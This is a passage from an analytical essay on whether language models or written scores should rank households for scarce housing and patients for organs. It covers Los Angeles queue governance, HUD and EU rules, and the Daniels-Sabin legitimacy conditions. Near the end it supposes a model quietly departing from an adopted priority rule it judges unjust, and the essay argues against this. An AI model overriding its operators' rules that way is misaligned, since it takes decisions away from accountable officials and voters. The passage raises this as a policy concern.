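Judging a model by its accuracy also favours the majority's view. When people split 60 to 40, as Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did over which of two patients should get a kidney, a model that always sides with the majority predicts the next person's choice correctly 60% of the time. A lottery weighted 60 to 40 is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model that ignores the minority therefore scores higher, and if the same people are in the minority on every question, it sides against them every time. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the whole distribution of choices and showing users several recommendations with their frequencies. Users would then see the disagreement, but someone would still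 have to decide who gets the kidney.

A majority can also be prejudiced. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained models on nurses' decisions, and the models copied a tendency to rate women as less urgent. Without it, they would have predicted the nurses' decisions slightly less well.

The people whose choices are used for training may not represent everyone else. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mainly from Western, educated and rich populations. They also tested their models on the same 132 people they used for training, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would predict anyone else's choices. Chandak and colleagues recruited doctors mainly through academic medical centres, for an hour of unpaid work. More data would correct this sampling bias only if it came from different people.

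A more practical objection is that the decision tree is about as accurate as Qwen-3-14B and easier to inspect. It got about 12 more answers right out of 1,320, a difference well within chance. The tree uses at most four questions to sort each pair of patients into one of at most 16 groups. It would fit on a page, and a patient who was given lower priority could find the branch that led to that decision.

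A language model should have an advantage with files that don't reduce to three numbers, but none of these fine-tuning experiments tested that. Even with such files, a model could extract the facts and leave the choice to the decision tree. The tree would still reflect the majority preferences of the same unrepresentative sample, but a board could read it and see what those preferences were. If members decided that drinking should not count, they could refit the tree without it and read the new tree to confirm the change. With Qwen-3-14B, they would have to retrain the 14-billion-parameter model, or an adapter for it, and then test whether the preference was gone.

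## Who has the authority to set priorities now

A board can refit a decision tree only if it has been given authority over the queue. The federal government, a regional body, local agencies and caseworkers share authority over who gets housing in Los Angeles, and much of that authority changed hands in 2025 and 2026.

### Federal rules for a local queue

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development funds homeless services through regional bodies called Continuums of Care. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires each continuum to run a common assessment system and to "establish and consistently follow written standards" for deciding which eligible households get which kind of housing. Each continuum's board must include at least one person who is or has been homeless.

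In 2014, HUD also began giving continuums guidance on whom to house first in permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term home with services for people with disabilities. HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) ended that guidance on November 21, 2025. In a follow-up on June 16, 2026, HUD (2026) explained that continuums no longer have to dedicate all such housing to "chronically homeless" people, roughly those with a disability who have been homeless for a long time or repeatedly. Communities may now set priorities by local need, and HUD encourages them to connect people quickly with addiction and mental health treatment. Existing projects must still follow their grant agreements.

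A separate notice from 2017 remains in force. It forbids local agencies to prioritise households by membership of a legally protected class, including a specific diagnosis or disability, according to the NC Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Coordinated Assessment Exchange* (2017). A household needs a member with a disability to qualify for supportive housing, but a particular diagnosis must not move it up the queue. This distinction would be hard to enforce on a language model that reads whole case files, because they usually include the diagnosis.

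Even local politicians were unsure how the federal and local rules fitted together. In December 2025, the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* asked officials to find out whether HUD's requirements on severity of need matched the region's own ranking system.

### How Los Angeles orders the queue

The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint agency of the city and county, long ran the region's queue. It used to rank people by their scores on the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) replaced that ranking with several steps:

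1. An adult or young person needs a score of at least 8, and a family at least 9. Staff can also put someone forward at a case conference, where they discuss people individually.
2. The household must be enrolled in a participating programme and have its identity documents on file.
3. Among those who qualify, staff set the order by time spent homeless, time enrolled in a programme, or case conference.

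Under the old system, someone with a score of 16 went ahead of someone with a 9. Under the new one, both pass the first step, and the person with the 9 can go first if they have been homeless longer.

New buildings follow a different procedure. For a building with 50 flats, staff notify 100 qualifying people, and the property's management processes their applications in the order they arrive. The last step is therefore first come, first served, which the system was meant to replace. Persad and colleagues' objection to queues applies here too, because an applicant with a working phone and an attentive caseworker can apply sooner.

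The document rule also affects who gets housed. In *LA CES Shifting to Doc Ready Housing Referrals* (2023), LAHSA announced a preference for households with their papers ready, and reported that different groups seemed equally represented among them. By that summer the preference had become a requirement, which staff could waive if the housing didn't need the documents or no other household in the county had them ready. Flats can be filled faster when applicants have their papers ready, but a missing social security card doesn't show that a household needs housing less.

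A revised tool with 19 questions has since replaced the questionnaire, at least for adults, according to a flyer for *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026).

Control of the queue then moved to Los Angeles County. On June 11, 2026, according to LAHSA, HUD announced that it would suspend all funding to the agency and the region's continuum. *Judge keeps Trump suspension of LAHSA on hold* (Schrank, 2026) reported on October 28 that a judge was still blocking the suspension. On October 26, the continuum's members had voted to give the county control of both the queue and its database (*LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead*, 2026). Mayor Karen Bass and some council members had wanted those roles for the city, arguing that it needed more say over who was placed in its housing. City officials backed the county after the two sides agreed on data sharing.

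According to LA Local's *Here's how you can weigh in on LA's homelessness response* (2026), anyone could join the continuum and probably take part in that vote. The vote would decide who ran the queue, but not whether a long wait should outrank a high score.

### Discretion and AI matching

Caseworkers also have some control over the order. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that case managers could press for housing for someone whose score understated how desperate they were. One of the 13 policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed said that "if a politician calls you and says this has to happen," staff had to do it, whatever the client's score. Others thought that clients and case managers inflated answers because they knew a high score led to housing.

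A model that ranked people from these records would also use the inflated answers. A politician could still phone, but a recorded ranking would make it easier to see that someone had jumped the queue.

Johnston and colleagues asked the policymakers about an AI matching system that Tang and colleagues (2023) had developed from Los Angeles data. It is a statistical system, not a language model. It assigns each person to one of three queues: services only, short-term help with rent, or permanent supportive housing. Each queue runs in order of arrival. Tang and colleagues estimated that about 300 more people would leave homelessness with this system than under past practice, an increase of 2%.

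The system's operators would have to choose a definition of racial fairness, which is the same kind of choice as setting *k* for the shelter. They could equalise the share of each group that gets supportive housing or the share that leaves homelessness, but one policy is very unlikely to do both. The policymakers disagreed about which to choose. One distrusted equalising the share that leaves homelessness because past neglect of Latino and Asian people could distort the predictions. Another objected to equalising the share that gets supportive housing because not everyone needs it.

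By the end of the interviews, five policymakers were positive about AI matching, seven had mixed feelings and one was opposed. Nearly all wanted people to stay involved. One warned that hurried case managers could turn the system's output into "a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule". OrgCode says this happened to its questionnaire.

These interviews are modest evidence of support. The researchers recruited participants through a contact at LAHSA and did not always correct misconceptions about AI. Only two of the 13 participants had been homeless themselves.

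### A national rule for organs

Organ allocation in the United States is more centralised. Under the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, a national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, writes the rules for which patient is offered a donated organ. Federal regulations require it to let its members and other interested people comment on proposed policies. The network publishes the final policy, including the points, so a patient's doctor can see which factors count.

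The network's lung policy, in force since March 2023, gives each candidate a score out of 100. Urgency and expected survival after the transplant initially contributed up to 25 points each, and the rest came from factors such as childhood, blood type and distance from the donor hospital. While developing such scores, the network invited patients, donor families and professionals to compare the factors in pairs. Its board treated the answers as advice when it set the weights. This gives the public's preferences a role without training a model on them.

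The network has also corrected an unjust rule. Hospitals used to estimate kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. As a result, many of these patients started building up waiting time later than they should have. In 2022 the network banned the adjustment, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to identify affected patients and apply to restore their lost time. It could do this because waiting time was a recorded number with a known starting point. If a model had ranked the patients from their notes, it would have been harder to work out how many places each one had lost.

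### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' evaluation of people's eligibility for essential benefits and services. The Act's preamble counts housing assistance among those benefits and services. Developers of high-risk systems must build in record-keeping and human oversight. A public body that uses such a system must assess its likely effect on people's rights and tell those affected that it is being used. They can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

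A system that only does preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk class, but never if it profiles people. An agency might use a model to extract facts from files and ordinary code to compute the order of priority. If the model estimates how vulnerable someone is, it would probably be profiling that person, even though the extraction may sound preparatory.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

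The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a decision may still count as automated if a caseworker approves nearly every ranking a model produces.

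In the United States, most of the relevant duties fall on the institution, whatever tool it uses. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act does the same for disability. These laws apply whichever group a bias favours, so a hospital could face a complaint if its model rated Black patients as more urgent than White patients with identical symptoms, as some models in the triage audits did. A 2024 federal health rule also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

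A continuum of care's written policies must give housing applicants a way to appeal its decisions, and staff must tell them they can file a discrimination complaint (Texas Homeless Network, 2018). Enforcement seemed weak at the time, since HUD's general monitoring guide had only two questions about the whole assessment and referral process.

The constitutional protection is narrower. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments, but the law entitled recipients to those benefits. Someone waiting for a scarce flat usually has no such entitlement. If a model helped set the order, a meaningful appeal would also require the agency to have kept the file, the exact prompt, the model's version and its original answer, since running the prompt again might produce a different answer.

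### Developers, prompts and public queues

A developer's influence is greatest where the institution's instructions don't cover a case. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes operators, which are businesses or agencies that build services on the model, from users, who talk to it. Under the constitution, Claude should generally trust operators more than users. It should follow operators' unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, but should not take part in illegal discrimination against users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also ranked the deploying business's instructions above the user's.

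In a housing queue, the county might be the operator and a caseworker the user. The household would be neither, because it appears only as a description in a file. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the interests of people in that position too. It asks Claude to weigh several values, in no particular order, including fair and equal treatment of all individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups. These two can conflict when two households compete for one flat, since equal treatment might favour a lottery and protecting the vulnerable would favour the needier household. The county would have to write its own rule into the prompt to settle the matter.

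No public agency appears to have documented a language model ordering a queue for housing or emergency care. The closest cases use other software. LAist reported that the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) would automatically match unsheltered people with shelter beds, using a real-time database of vacancies instead of its spreadsheets. Johnston and colleagues cite work by Kuo and colleagues (2023) on a prioritisation tool that homeless services already use, which relies on government records instead of a questionnaire.

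Informal use of a language model would be harder to detect than official use. A caseworker with five files and one vacancy can paste the files into a chatbot and ask who should come first. The model would then influence the agency's queue, even though the agency had not chosen the model, the prompt or the priority rule.

### Four conditions for a legitimate procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin (1997) asked what could make rationing decisions legitimate when people can't agree on a principle. They were writing about American health insurers, and called their answer "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

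- The decisions and the reasons for them must be public.
- The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs under limited resources.
- People must be able to challenge a decision, and the institution must be able to revise its policy in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Someone must enforce the first three conditions.

The same conditions can be applied to the three forms that a priority rule might take.

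| Condition | Written score | Prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | The agency can publish every question and its points | The agency can publish the wording, but the model's defaults fill any gaps | The agency can publish the training choices, but these may not explain a particular ranking |
| Relevance | A board can debate each question | A board can debate each criterion, then test whether the model adds others | The model may learn reasons that nobody stated |
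| Appeal and revision | Staff recalculate the score, or the board changes the points | Staff correct the file and ask again, though the answer may also change by chance | Staff can correct the file, but new priorities need retraining |
| Enforcement | An auditor recalculates a sample | An auditor checks stored answers and repeats the tests when the model changes | An auditor does the same and also checks the training data |

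A prompt is less public than its resemblance to a written rule suggests. Suppose the shelter publishes the instruction "put the household in greatest need first". Residents can read it, but they can't tell whether the model counts a child, a psychiatric diagnosis or a poor home country as a sign of need. Counting a poor home country might pass the relevance test, since several large models seem to favour requesters from poorer countries because of their poverty, but it would fail the publicity test if nobody had announced it. A prompt that listed the facts to count, with their weights, would come much closer to meeting the conditions, but it would then be a scoring system.

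Fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because the agency may know exactly whose choices it used and still be unable to tell household C why it was ranked where it was. "People like those in our survey would probably have chosen E" is a prediction, and C could fairly ask why those people would have chosen E.

Existing written scores don't always meet the conditions either. Johnston and colleagues report that the Los Angeles system withholds some information about matching from clients to protect them, manage their expectations or prevent gaming. The policymakers were divided about telling people their place in line. One feared people would stop engaging with the government if they learned the wait was ten years. Another was uneasy about the idea but admitted a homeless person would want to know.

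A model could help a board meet the relevance condition by finding arguments the board had missed. In *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), OpenAI's o3 played two panels of six characters, such as a nurse and a disability-rights advocate, who debated how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Both panels chose to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a weighted lottery. When a legal adviser and a Kantian philosopher replaced two members, the debate focused more on legal risk and public trust. Such a debate could help a committee prepare for a public meeting, but it can't replace the meeting because the simulated advocate doesn't represent anyone.

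### When the adopted rule is unjust

Public institutions in Los Angeles backed the VI-SPDAT despite its racial bias. In Route Fifty's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023), LAHSA said that it had kept using its system for adults because the need was so great, and that it had done "a decent job" of connecting different racial groups to housing.

That claim had some support. According to Johnston and colleagues, a LAHSA committee found that Black clients got supportive housing at least as often as other groups, though they returned to homelessness much more often. The bias in the scores therefore did not simply carry over into placements. Other criteria and caseworkers' exceptions may have offset it, but equal rates don't prove that housing went to the neediest people in each group.

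Correction was slow. A committee had raised concerns by 2019, the score stopped being the main factor in 2023, and the replacement questionnaire was in use for training by April 2026. The rule was public and open to revision, but this did little to help the people who lost out in those years.

Daniels and Sabin's conditions concern the procedure, so they can't rule out a wrong result. A properly adopted score can still put the wrong household last, just as a properly run trial can convict an innocent person. The conditions do provide a way to find the mistake and someone with the authority to fix it. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the institution acts, so defenders of written rules have good reason to insist on deadlines for reviewing them.

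Letting a capable model depart from a rule when the result looks unjust is appealing in the case of the VI-SPDAT, whose bias is well documented, but less so where people disagree about what justice requires. Some people will see HUD's withdrawal of its old order of priority as abandoning the most vulnerable, while others will welcome the freedom to put treatment or local needs first. A model that quietly corrected either the new policy or the old one would favor one side of a political dispute, and its developer would have more influence over the queue than the voters of Los Angeles.

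Case conferences offer a less drastic option. Staff in Los Angeles can already use them to put forward someone whose score is too low. A model could search the files for such people and point to the passage that suggests a mistake, and staff would check it and make the case. The flags would also affect the priority order, since a household that nobody flags may never be discussed. The agency would have to check a random sample of unflagged files to see whether the model was overlooking the same people as the questionnaire.
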